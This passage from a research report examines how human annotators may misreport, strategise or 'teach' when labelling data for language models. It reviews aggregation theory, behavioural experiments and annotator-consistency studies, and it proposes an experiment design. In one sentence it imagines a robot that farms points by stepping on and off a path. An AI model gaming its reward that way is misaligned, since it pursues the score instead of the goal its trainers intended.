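C is larger when the comparisons give less information about the best model. The first term is the loss from using a median instead of an average, and the second is the loss from estimating the weights. Going from 10 annotators to 40 halves the first term but quadruples the second, unless each annotator also judges 16 times as many pairs. If all the annotators want the same thing, the first term disappears but the factor of k remains in the second, so the developer gets a weaker guarantee even though it didn't need the protection.

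The first term also looks too optimistic. It assumes that the median and the average converge as the number of annotators grows, but they don't when opinion is lopsided. If 60% of annotators have a weight of 0.2 on length and 40% have a weight of -1.0, the average is -0.28 and the median is 0.2, however many people the developer hires. The median method would then produce a model that favours long answers, even though the people who dislike them care five times as much. That may be acceptable if it prevents exaggeration.

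The assumption of independent features also rules out the trade-off that caused the problem in the wordy-model example, where the correct answer was the longer one. When a model must choose between features, the size of the weights matters as well as their direction, and taking the median doesn't help if the whole pool exaggerates. If three annotators all act as though their weight on length were -2.94, the median is also -2.94. The median limits a minority's influence, so it doesn't correct for teaching that most of the pool shares.

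### Later work

Kleine Buening and colleagues ask how annotators might manipulate noisy labels. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues start from the preferences themselves and ask which ways of combining them give people no reason to lie.

One of their results is that ordinary pooled training serves each annotator as well as a lottery would, provided the model gets the same kinds of questions in use as in training. For each question, the lottery picks an annotator at random and copies that person's choice. The outcome therefore depends only on how often people choose each answer.

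If every annotator always clicks the answer they prefer, however slightly, pooled training is strategyproof, because nobody can click more consistently than that. But the clicks then no longer reflect how strong each preference is. If the three annotators from the earlier example behaved this way, two clicks in three would go to the longer answer and the fitted weight would be 0.69, although their true weights average 0. Real annotators waver when their preference is mild, so a strategic annotator can still manipulate pooled training by wavering less.

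Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that a broader family of rules is strategyproof. Under these rules, annotators in effect vote on each question separately, and a vote for an answer can never reduce its chances. One of them, random dictatorship, answers each question as a randomly drawn annotator would. Your answer matters only if you are drawn, and then you want your true choice to be copied. A single model can at least closely approximate the average result of this lottery.

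Random dictatorship can lose almost all of the available value, for example when a few people feel strongly and a large majority leans weakly the other way. Wojtowicz and colleagues measured this loss using people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. The loss was limited in all four datasets, and smaller where people agreed more. On the language-model answers, random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than a model that chose at random would have, but so did pooled training and the rule that maximised total value.

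These calculations assume the recorded choices are honest, so they estimate what would be lost by protecting against overstatement but don't show that this protection is needed. They also describe each language-model answer by only 15 features, and Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees weaken when the features miss things people care about.

Some researchers propose giving annotators a reason to be honest. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models a platform that collects feedback in rounds from workers who may lie. It calls the platform's rule truthful if honest workers gain more influence or pay over the whole period. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older schemes, such as the Bayesian truth serum, that use payments to encourage honest opinions when nobody can check the right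 answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical.

### Whether people do this

Every result so far shows that annotators could gain by lying, but none shows that they lie. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* describes annotators as strategic once they understand how their answers are combined, but it supports this only with the formal result about the Borda count.

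The best behavioural evidence comes from recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or products for people based on their past behaviour. For *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and recruited 750 people online. They kept 657 after excluding the rest for technical faults, failed attention checks or extreme values.

Each participant listened to songs for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. Half had been told that they would get music recommendations based on their taste at the end, and half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, a third of the participants were told that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and a third that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest were told to behave as they would on a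 service such as Spotify. The player picked every song at random, so differences in behaviour couldn't come from differences in the music.

Participants who thought the algorithm tracked likes and dislikes liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it tracked listening time. Participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and clicked controls such as pause and rewind 6.9 more times.

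People might have done this to please the researchers. Cen and colleagues reply that the instructions never mentioned the pause and rewind controls, and that people told about listening time used the like and dislike buttons less, though nobody had mentioned those buttons either. That seems a good answer, and the participants evidently had their own ideas about how such systems learn.

But pressing a button more often isn't lying. Someone who likes 12 songs tells the system more by pressing the button for all of them than by pressing it for six. Cen and colleagues didn't know which songs people enjoyed, so their experiment can't show how many of the extra clicks were false.

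The evidence of false clicks comes from the survey afterwards. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear similar bands, explaining that "sometimes you gotta play along with the algorithm". Another said they clicked "like" on things they disliked and "dislike" on things they liked so that YouTube couldn't pigeonhole them. About 47% of participants reported doing something like this on their own accounts, 28% did not, and the rest were unclear. The 47% is a rough figure because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions whose results varied widely, and the question gave participants examples of such behaviour.

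Cen and colleagues call all of this strategic, but in this report's terms the Blink-182 fan is closer to a teacher. The system is meant to recommend music the fan likes, and the fan made the false click to help it do that. The study supports the idea that people adjust their feedback to suit what they think is learning from it. But each person's clicks affected only their own recommendations, so the study offers little evidence that people would overstate their views to outvote someone else.

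Paid annotators have less to gain than these listeners, because the model they train will mostly talk to other people and they may never use it themselves. In the music experiment, the prospect of recommendations led frequent users of music services to like or dislike 4.7 more songs, and infrequent users 1.5 more, which suggests that people put in more effort when they will benefit more. Annotators in the role Coyne calls extension have no personal stake in the answers, and gold-standard checks discourage strategic answers.

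Each paid annotator also has little influence. Suppose a developer pools the choices of 40 annotators, 39 of whom don't care about length. If the other has a weight of -0.5 on length, the fitted weight is -0.01 when they answer honestly and -0.05 when they always pick the shorter answer. A group has much more influence. If ten of the 40 share that weight, the fitted weight is -0.12 when they answer honestly and -0.51 when they always pick the shorter answer. Strategic answers from paid annotators are therefore most likely to matter where many annotators share a strong view, as they might on a political or religious question, and that view differs from the developer's.

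Ordinary users who rate a chatbot's answers are more like the music listeners, because they will keep using the system. They also face fewer checks. *Users as Annotators* (2025), which proposes a way to filter such feedback, notes that developers can't use contracts, performance tests or gold-standard questions with anonymous users.

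## Experiments on people who know they are training a machine

In a study by Cen and colleagues, music listeners pressed more buttons when they thought an algorithm was learning from their presses, but each listener was training a system for their own use. Other researchers have asked people to act for the benefit of a learner, or told them that an AI would learn from their choices. None of these studies included people who label text for language models, so the results apply to annotators only as far as their situation is similar.

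### Showing a route to a partner

The formula for a walker who teaches by degrees comes from *Showing versus Doing*, which also describes two experiments with people moving through a grid on a screen. In one, 59 workers on Mechanical Turk had to reach whichever of three symbols held a reward. The researchers paid some of them for reaching it and the others according to how well a partner did on the same task after seeing their routes. The partner didn't know where the reward was.

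People who had a partner more often chose routes that ruled out the other symbols early, even though the partner could work out the answer from where the route ended. If the reward was up and to the right, they tended to go up first, because someone who went right first might be heading for the symbol in the lower right corner. They took the more informative route in about 61% of the trials where it was available, compared with 35% for people who were only collecting the reward.

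When the reward was in the lower right corner, the formula predicted that people with a partner would move like everyone else, but they zigzagged on about 28% of trials, compared with about 9% for the others. The researchers suggest that people with a partner zigzagged to signal that they were heading straight for the symbol. People seem to have their own ideas about what a learner will understand, and a learner that corrects for teaching would need to account for those ideas too.

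The other experiment is closer to teaching a set of values. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or cost two points. The researchers told all 58 participants which colours were safe. They told one group to play for points, and the other that someone would watch their moves and then cross a different grid, and that they would also receive the points this person won.

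People playing for points took the shortest sensible route. People showing which colours were safe spread their visits more evenly over the safe colours and stayed on coloured tiles when they could have used white ones, which everyone knew were safe. They also returned to tiles they had already visited, an average of 1.38 times compared with 0.10 for people playing for points. Stepping back and forth between two safe colours delays reaching the goal but shows clearly that both are safe.

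The researchers then gave the routes to a standard algorithm that infers rewards from behaviour and assumes that people are simply doing the task. The algorithm recovered the tiles' true values better from the showing routes. A literal learner that infers what the person values can therefore benefit from teaching, as Milli and Dragan's proof would lead us to expect. A learner that copied the moves would have learned to pace back and forth between tiles. Supervised fine-tuning is closer to copying, which is why the writer who put warnings in 60% of their demonstrations did harm by following the same instinct to teach.

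The researchers told these people to teach, paid them for their partner's success, and put no penalty on detours over safe tiles in the grid. Both groups won about the same number of points. The partner was also another person, and people may expect a machine to understand less, or different things. The experiments show how people teach when they set out to, but not how often annotators would teach without being asked. Other researchers have since re-analysed the routes to see whether a learner should assume that people are teaching.

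### Praise and blame as messages

Feedback on someone else's behaviour is closer to what most annotators give. In 2019, Ho and colleagues reported experiments in which people who trained a learner with rewards and punishments mostly used them to signal what they wanted, rather than as amounts for the learner to collect.

The difference matters when a machine is built to maximise its total points. Suppose a trainer gives a robot 2 points whenever it steps onto a path and takes away 1 when it steps off. Another person would read the points as a message to stay on the path, but the robot will step on and off forever, gaining a point each time.

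MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people's feedback also depends on the learner's current behaviour. A trainer may praise a beginner for a move that would get a skilled learner no praise. Similarly, one explanation for the driving game results in Christiano and colleagues' work is that contractors favoured any progress toward passing other cars.

If annotators of language models do the same, labels collected months apart may not mean the same thing. Suppose a model usually writes 600 words and then produces a 300-word answer. An annotator who wants shorter answers might give it four out of five. Six months later, when the model usually writes 150 words, the same annotator might give the same answer two out of five. A reward model trained on both ratings would learn a score of three, as if the difference were noise. Choices between two answers should be less affected, because the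 annotator can compare the answers directly, though the annotator can still choose with the model's usual habits in mind.

### Rejecting low offers to train an AI

The experiments most often cited as evidence that people change their choices to train AI use the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the split, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30% of the total.

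In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people responded to 24 offers of between $1 and $6 out of $10. Half the offers came from an AI and half from other people. The researchers told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and reminded them throughout using a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI". They told the other 103 nothing about training.

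The people training the AI accepted fewer offers of $1 to $3, which the researchers had classed as unfair, than the other group did. The two groups accepted fair offers about equally often. The published test statistics imply a difference of roughly 0.36 standard deviations for unfair offers, which psychologists would usually call small to moderate. Whether an offer came from the AI or from a person made no significant difference.

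Participants in this experiment might have trained the AI for their own benefit, since they would earn more when they met an AI that had learned to offer $5 instead of $2. So the researchers repeated the experiment with a third group, whose responses would train an AI that only other people would meet.

This group rejected unfair offers as often as the people who were training an AI for themselves, and both groups rejected more of them than the control group, who knew nothing about training. The differences from the control group were about 0.69 and 0.62 standard deviations. The second figure compares the same two conditions as the 0.36 in the first experiment, so the size of the effect is uncertain even within one laboratory. This time the people training an AI also accepted fewer $4 offers, which the researchers had counted as fair. Some may have been holding out for an even split.

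Participants did give up reward, as the title says, but not much. The researchers picked one of the 24 rounds at random and paid 5% of what the participant had earned in it. If each amount came up equally often, someone who rejected all 12 unfair offers gave up about 5 cents on average, out of about 17.5 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently with more at stake, and earlier research found that people accept more unfair offers when the sums are larger. Small stakes may not be a serious weakness here, because an annotator who rejects the answer they prefer also gives up very little, though one who fails a gold-standard check can lose the job.

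Even a modest change in people's answers could mislead an AI that takes them literally. Suppose people would ordinarily accept an offer of $2 out of $10 four times in five, and an offer of $5 every time. An AI that maximises its own share will offer $2, which earns it $6.40 on average (0.8 × $8), compared with $5 from an even split. If people accept the $2 offer only half the time while they are training the AI, that offer earns it $4 on average, and it will offer $5 instead. The participants would get the AI they wanted, but the AI would be wrong about how people respond when they aren't training anything, and the data would mislead a developer who wanted to predict ordinary behaviour.

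### Whether they were teaching

In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, the same researchers (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reported five experiments and tested whether the change in behaviour outlasts the training. As before, people who were told they were training an AI changed their responses to make its offers fairer, whether or not they stood to benefit. The researchers then invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train anything. Those who had trained the AI kept up the changed behaviour, and the researchers concluded that it had become a habit.

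Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) changed the AI's task in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, telling some participants that they were training an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would make later. Participants who would meet the AI themselves had two reasons to accept low offers. They would receive the money, and they would teach the AI to accept low offers they might make to it in the next session. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues interpret this as intuition, driven by social norms, overriding deliberate calculation.

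There are several ways to explain why someone would reject a low offer in these games, and they lead to different expectations.

| Explanation | Rejects more when training an AI for others to meet | Still rejects more after training ends | Rejects low offers when training a responder for later use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants better offers for themselves later | No | No | No |
| Wants the AI to treat people fairly | Yes | No | Yes |
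| Wants to be seen acting fairly | Yes | Only if they still feel observed | Yes |
| What participants did | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Self-interest is a poor explanation for what participants did, both during training and after it. Wanting the AI to be fair would explain why they rejected low offers during training, but not why they continued afterward. Adding habit explains that, since people who have rejected low offers for a whole session may keep doing so, but habit alone can't explain why they started.

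It is harder to tell whether participants wanted to make the AI fair or wanted to act fairly because they felt watched. In the 2023 experiments, only people who were training the AI saw the webcam picture. It was meant to remind them of the training, but it could also have made them feel watched, and people who feel watched may be keener to do the right thing. A control group that saw the same picture with a message saying that researchers would analyse the responses would help separate the two motives, because those participants would feel equally observed but have nothing to teach.

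The researchers didn't ask participants for their reasons. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a Washington University in St. Louis news article about the 2024 experiments, Kool says the experiments may have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair, and that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". Treiman and colleagues suggested in 2023 that people might also train an AI to be fair to others in the hope that others were doing the same for them.

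It's hard to call this teaching in the strict sense, because in the 2023 instructions Treiman and colleagues told people that an AI would learn from their choices, but not how. It might have been learning to make fair offers, to keep as much money as possible or to leave the participant with as little as possible. Someone trying to choose the most instructive response would have to guess which, and might have answered differently for each. Rejecting a $2 offer is a reasonable lesson under several of these guesses, but people also do it in this game when no AI is learning from them. I read the series as good evidence that telling people about training changes what they choose, and as weaker evidence that they work out what the learner will infer.

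The habit result suggests that an annotator who spends months marking down hedged answers to correct a model may come to dislike hedging. It would then be correct to read the labels literally, as the annotator's own judgment, even though the job partly shaped that judgment. However, only people who accepted the invitation played the second session, and some may not have believed that the training had stopped.

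People may also have unfair aims for an AI. Treiman and colleagues cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to make racist and sexist remarks, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. In this report's terms, those users were strategic annotators, because they knew what Microsoft wanted and worked against it.

### What the annotator thinks the learner can do

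Teachers also adapt their lessons to the pupil's ability. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, studied this in people who compare clips of an agent's behaviour. In their example, a car can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff edge or a long road well away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, but the long one is better if it sometimes swerves. An annotator who has only seen a clip of a perfect run along the cliff may teach a car that swerves to take the short road, where it could go over the edge.

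The usual formula scores only what happens in the clip. An alternative, the regret-based model, scores each action by how good it would be if the agent then behaved perfectly. Dandekar and colleagues replace perfect behaviour with whatever behaviour the annotator expects from the agent after training. Their belief-based preference model can be written as

$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-c\,(G_1 - G_2))}, \qquad G = \sum_t \gamma^t A^{\text{belief}}(s_t, a_t)$$

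Here s_t and a_t are the situation and the action at step t of a clip. A^belief measures how much better that action is than the agent's usual choice in that situation, assuming the agent behaves as the annotator expects. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later steps count for less, and c sets how reliably the annotator picks the better clip.

Suppose two annotators compare the same clips of a risky move and a safe one. The risky move leads to a point where the agent either wins or loses, and both annotators agree that a win is worth 1 point, a loss −1 and the safe move 0. The first expects the agent always to win, so she values the risky move 1 point above the safe one and, with c = 1 and no discounting, chooses it 73% of the time. The second expects the agent to lose four times in five, so he values the risky move 0.6 points below the safe one and chooses it 35% of the time.

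A belief-based annotator isn't quite teaching, because they judge how well things will go if this agent makes this move. A pedagogic annotator considers what the model will infer from the label. The two can disagree, for example when an annotator thinks a move suits the agent but expects the reward model to learn the wrong thing if that move is labeled as better.

It is also less clear what a belief about the agent's later behavior would refer to in text. When an annotator judges a complete answer about a pumpkin, the agent does nothing afterwards. Expectations matter more when the model has to continue, as when an agent proposes the first step of a risky database change. They may also matter when the model has to imitate an answer without the knowledge behind it. An annotator might choose a cautious answer over a confident, correct one because they expect the model to copy the confidence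 and get other facts wrong.

### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief, for a fixed set of pairs, as any belief that would lead an annotator to give the labels that produce the best possible trained agent. With unlimited error-free labels and an agent able to learn any behaviour, the annotator should assume the agent behaves perfectly. Otherwise, the ideal belief may be that the agent behaves less well.

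They then prove a limit on the damage from a wrong belief. If the annotator's estimate of the value of one action in one situation differs from the ideal by δ, then

$$J(\text{agent trained on these labels}) \geq J(\text{best trained agent}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where J is an agent's expected total reward. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.5, the loss is at most 5 points. For errors in several situations, the simplest version of the limit uses the largest error, and a tighter one gives more weight to situations the agent often meets.

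The proof assumes that each label compares two single moves, that labels contain no random error, and that the agent stores a separate choice for every situation and follows every label. Dandekar and colleagues extend it to noisy labels but not to agents that generalise from one situation to another. Language models generalise in this way, so the limit doesn't cover them.

The definition of the ideal also leaves a gap, because several beliefs can produce the same labels and Dandekar and colleagues measure δ from the nearest ideal one. If the trained agent would always win after the risky move, any annotator who expects it to lose less than half the time gives the right label. One who expects it to lose 51% of the time chooses the safe move, and the agent misses out on nearly a whole point. But this annotator's belief is only about 0.02 away from one that gives the right label, so with γ =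 0.9 the formula would limit the loss to about 0.2. The limit seems to hold only if δ is measured from the true value of the action, as it is in their proof.

They also tested the idea in a simulation without people. An agent crossed a grid of 49 squares with a goal and two cliffs, making some fraction of its moves at random. A simulated annotator labelled its routes while assuming a fraction of random moves that could differ from the actual one. The table gives the trained agent's average return, where higher is better.

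| Random moves the annotator assumed | Agent with 0% random moves | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | **7.92** | **3.11** | -4.07 | -8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | -4.92 | -10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | -0.88 | **-3.70** | -8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | -0.32 | -4.14 | **-7.36** |

The correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, where an annotator who assumed perfect behaviour did better than one who was right, by 3.11 to 1.47. Among wrong beliefs, those closer to the truth didn't always do better. For the agent that never moved at random, assuming 50% random moves did about as well as assuming 10%, and better than assuming 30%.

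Dandekar and colleagues conclude that it is often a mistake to assume a perfect agent. The table supports this for the two clumsier agents, but the losses were small. Assuming perfection lost 0.37 points when 30% of the agent's moves were random, which is close to the margin of error, and 1.09 points when 50% were. Underrating the agent that never moved at random lost between 4.43 and 6.21 points. On average across these four columns, an annotator who knew nothing about the agent would have done best by assuming it was perfect, though that could easily change in a grid with more cliffs.

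### Watching the car crash first

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's beliefs affect their choices by having 259 participants each compare 15 pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal. In each pair, one clip showed faster driving that would be dangerous if done imperfectly, such as overtaking a slow car on a single-lane road, and the other showed the car waiting behind.

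Dandekar and colleagues told three groups of people that their answers would help improve a self-driving car. Before the comparisons, one group watched a video of the car driving well and overtaking successfully, another watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles, and a control group saw no video. The researchers worded the control group's instructions so that people would think about a learner rather than just rate the clips.

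Participants who had seen the crash chose the safer driving more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which means that a randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more safety-minded average than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and p = 0.847 for the good one), so the experiment doesn't show which video changed people's choices, or whether both did.

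The analysis also left out many answers. Attention checks kept only the 146 people who strongly preferred the good driving in two obvious pairs and said they were extremely confident. The researchers randomly dropped eight of them to make three groups of 46. They then used only the answers given with extremely high confidence, because in their experience low confidence on such websites usually means that people are rushing.

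That is a reasonable worry about online participants, but the filter may remove the people of most interest. Someone's opinion of the car should affect their choice most when they are torn between fast and safe driving. The videos could also have affected participants' confidence. If a crash made them surer of their cautious answers and less sure of their bold ones, the filter would make the group look more cautious even if its choices hadn't changed.

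The crash may have made people more nervous about roads in general. To check that it had changed their view of this car, Dandekar and colleagues asked participants which skills the car should learn and had GPT-4 rate the safety concerns in their answers. People who had seen the crash expressed more concern, but anyone who has just watched a car hit an obstacle is likely to mention obstacles, whatever they expect of the car after training. A video of a human driver crashing on the same road would have been a useful comparison. If it made people just as cautious, beliefs about the learner would explain little of their caution.

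Annotators of language models form beliefs about a model's ability without watching a video, because they read its answers all day. A developer who chooses which answers they see also influences those beliefs, perhaps without meaning to. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing people a representative sample of the agent's current behaviour, and warn that a selective sample could be used to steer the labels.

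### How far these people are from annotators

Participants in all these experiments changed their behavior after finding out something about who or what would learn from them. They did so within minutes, with little or no money at stake, and often for a stranger's benefit. Annotators also know that a model will learn from their work, so it is hard to assume that this knowledge doesn't affect them.

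The experiments also made it easy to tell what to teach. Participants had a goal to point out, a colour to mark as safe, an unfair offer to refuse or a cautious driver to favour, and nearly everyone would have agreed on what the learner should know. An annotator comparing two answers about mortgages has to decide whether to teach length, tone, accuracy or caution, and may not know which of these the model lacks. Many would probably pick the answer they think is better.

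None of the researchers gave participants a long set of guidelines. Dandekar and colleagues used gold-standard items as attention checks, but these concerned a crash and a run red light, where the right answer was obvious. No participant risked losing a job by disagreeing with a checker over a hard case, or had to keep their choices consistent with those of 40 colleagues. These pressures could suppress teaching, or replace it with attempts to guess what the developer wants. We can't tell from the experiments how strong any of them is.

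These experiments also compare groups of people, so they show an average shift but not which answers changed. In Treiman and colleagues' experiments, some of the people training the AI would have refused a $2 offer even if they hadn't been training it. Similarly, a developer can't tell from a click on the shorter answer about the pumpkin whether the person was teaching the model or reporting a preference. No one has yet published a version of these experiments in which people choose between pieces of text and the learner is a language model.

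## How to test whether annotators are teaching

A developer could run the missing experiment on its own annotators by giving them real model outputs and telling different groups different things about what their labels are for. The results would be hard to interpret if many labels came from people with no opinion, who are neither reporting a preference nor teaching. The developer would need a rough idea of how common such labels are before it looks for signs of teaching in the rest.

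### Labels with no settled view behind them

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts and genuine preferences. Measurement artefacts come from a fault in the task or in how the person did it, such as misreading the scale. Some of the genuine preferences are still unsettled.

To tell non-attitudes, constructed preferences and careless reading apart, researchers check whether a person gives the same answer when nothing that should matter has changed. The person might see the same item weeks later, the same question in different words, the same two responses in the opposite order, or another item that raises the same value. Answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, those that change with the wording suggest constructed preferences, and those that change with the order suggest careless reading.

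Researchers looked for repeated items in PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. They found 44 cases in which a person had rated the same response to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type | Example from PRISM | One person's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 | 25 |
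| Constructed preference | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's message | 47, 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person | 63, 85 | 1 |

The 44 cases were all selected for being inconsistent, so they can't show what share of PRISM's ratings are non-attitudes, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They also classified each case partly by whether its content gave anyone a reason to have a preference. This made it likely that greetings, thanks and similar exchanges would be classified as non-attitudes, and all 18 such cases were.

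Their other dataset comes from *PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people recruited on Prolific each rated the same 150 requests to an AI from 0 (harmless) to 100. Three pairs of these requests asked for essentially the same thing in different words. On those pairs, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But the first wording also scored about 15 points higher on average, so many people may have seen a real difference between the two.

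### What happens when the inconsistent annotators go

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out the less consistent annotators reverses the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests and shifts the average rating by 13.2 points. Their appendix supports smaller numbers. The 13.2 points is the gap between the average ratings of the more and less consistent halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points.

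To reach verdicts, they repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a request as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests compared with panels drawn from everyone, and panels from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two. Removing the less consistent annotators changed the verdict on only 17 of the 150 requests, or about 11%.

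That would still matter for a safety dataset, but it depends on how they measured inconsistency:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of a person's ratings within one theme}}{\text{variance expected in a random set of that person's ratings}}$$

A theme is a topic such as self-harm or privacy. On this measure, someone who gives every request about self-harm a score of 80 looks very consistent, while someone who gives 20 to a worried parent's question and 95 to a request for instructions looks inconsistent, although the second person may be reading more carefully. Li and colleagues built their dataset to run from mild requests to severe ones, and ratings rose with the intended severity (a correlation of 0.59), so a careful annotator's scores should vary within a theme. This may also explain why the "consistent" annotators found the requests more harmful on average, since people who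 react to the topic alone would give high scores to mild requests too.

The repeated and reworded items are better evidence that some labels carry little information, and such labels can do harm. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) randomly reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's data and trained reward models on them. With 10% reversed, a small reward model's accuracy on new pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points, which a developer would probably not notice. But the model relied more on length as the labels got worse, and the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them reversed. A reward model can therefore favor long answers more strongly because its labels carry less information, even if no annotator prefers or teaches length.

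### Why consistency can't reveal teaching

Dropping inconsistent annotators before looking for teaching could make teaching seem more common than it is, because the people who are teaching may be the most consistent.

Suppose three annotators each see a pair of answers that differ only in length, and later see the same pair again and answer it afresh. One has no view and picks the shorter answer half the time. The literal annotator from the wordy-model example picks it 62% of the time, and the annotator who is teaching that model to be brief picks it 95% of the time. Someone who picks the shorter answer with probability p gives the same answer twice with probability

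$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

The chance of repeating an earlier answer is 50% for the person with no view, 53% for the literal annotator and about 90% for the teacher. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating at least 15 to 20 items per annotator, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. On 20 repeated pairs, the person with no view would match their earlier answer about 10 times, the literal annotator 10 or 11 times and the teacher 18 times. A developer who kept only the most consistent people would keep the teacher and lose both the person with no view and the literal annotator, who reports honestly. The problem is worst on close pairs. Real sets also include many pairs with a clear winner, on which a literal annotator would be much more consistent.

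Teaching can also make an annotator look inconsistent. If an annotator stops marking down hedged answers once the model has stopped hedging, their rating of a repeated hedged answer would change, and the change would look like a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues call consistency necessary but not sufficient. Their example is an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and so passes every retest while rating something the developer didn't ask about. They also found that age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the inconsistency in PluriHarms, so a developer can't avoid the problem by hiring different kinds of people. To detect teaching, the developer has to change the annotators' reason to teach and see whether their choices change.

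### Changing the reason to teach

The researcher randomly assigns each annotator to one of two messages. One says that their choices will train the next version of the assistant. The other says that their choices will go into a one-off report comparing two assistants, and that no model will learn from them. Everything else stays the same, including the pay, the guidelines, and the message's length and position. Wu cites 2025 work by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues in which simple changes to wording or display shifted annotators' preferences, so even small layout differences could be mistaken for an effect of the message.

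The message about the report has to be true, because misleading paid workers would be wrong and would make them less likely to believe later messages. The developer therefore has to produce the report and cannot train on these labels.

The researcher also randomises whether annotators first read a sample of the model's recent answers, which would show a teacher what to correct. The sample may affect a literal annotator too, because a 300-word answer looks short after ten long ones. But that effect should be about equal in both message groups, whereas a teacher has a use for the information only if a model will learn from the choices. The best evidence of teaching is therefore a larger effect of the sample among people who expect their choices to train a model.

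Each annotator should receive only one message. Treiman and colleagues found that people's changed behaviour persisted after the AI training ended, so an annotator who saw the training message first might keep teaching after seeing the other one.

All the groups judge the same pairs, because if one group happened to get harder pairs, the difference could easily hide the effect of the message. In PluriHarms, the content of the requests explained about 27% of the variation in ratings, and the annotators' personal traits explained about 2%. The pairs should include lengths above and below what people are likely to want, including a choice like the one between 150 and 200 words, because a literal annotator and a teacher both favour the shorter answer when every answer is too long. The group that expects a report shows what the ideal length is.

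### Two questions and a reason

A further group answers two questions about each pair, "Which do you prefer?" and "Which should the model learn from?" There is a precedent in *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), where 100 annotators saw two answers to a question from an online platform and chose which looked more like a real user's and which they would rather like or endorse. Both questions were on one page, with an instruction to treat them as separate judgments.

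In a test of teaching, the questions are probably better asked on separate pages, with other items in between and the order varied. People who see them side by side may assume the answers are supposed to differ. The group should be separate from the main experiment for the same reason.

Suppose annotators' answers to the two questions differ on 12% of pairs. On 10%, they prefer the longer response but would have the model learn from the shorter one, and on 2% they prefer the shorter but would have it learn from the longer. Detecting this gap of 8 percentage points takes only about 145 pairs in total, before allowing for several judgments from each person. A test this small can show whether annotators distinguish the two questions at all.

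Asking annotators which response they prefer and which one the model should learn from doesn't show which question they have in mind during their ordinary work. To find out, the researcher compares the two sets of answers with labels from people who were simply asked which response is better. If those labels match the "learn from" answers on pairs where the two sets disagree, the annotators are probably thinking about the model.

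The researcher should also ask annotators for their reasons, but not rely on them heavily. Wu had 50 people on Prolific compare pairs of AI responses, 20 pairs each. For four of the 20, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to justify the choice. People failed to object in 91% of these cases, and 39 of the 50 never objected. Some wrote reasons based entirely on the response they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so a few may have noticed and said nothing. Either way, people may make up their written reasons after choosing.

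A reason is more useful if the annotator writes it with both responses in view. But a remark such as "it always rambles" is only weak evidence that the annotator is teaching, and the researcher should check whether such remarks are more common among people who expect to train a model. A small sample of items is enough. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) asked 32 professional annotators to explain their judgments on 100 items each, and let them pause between batches because explaining took so much mental effort.

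### What each explanation predicts

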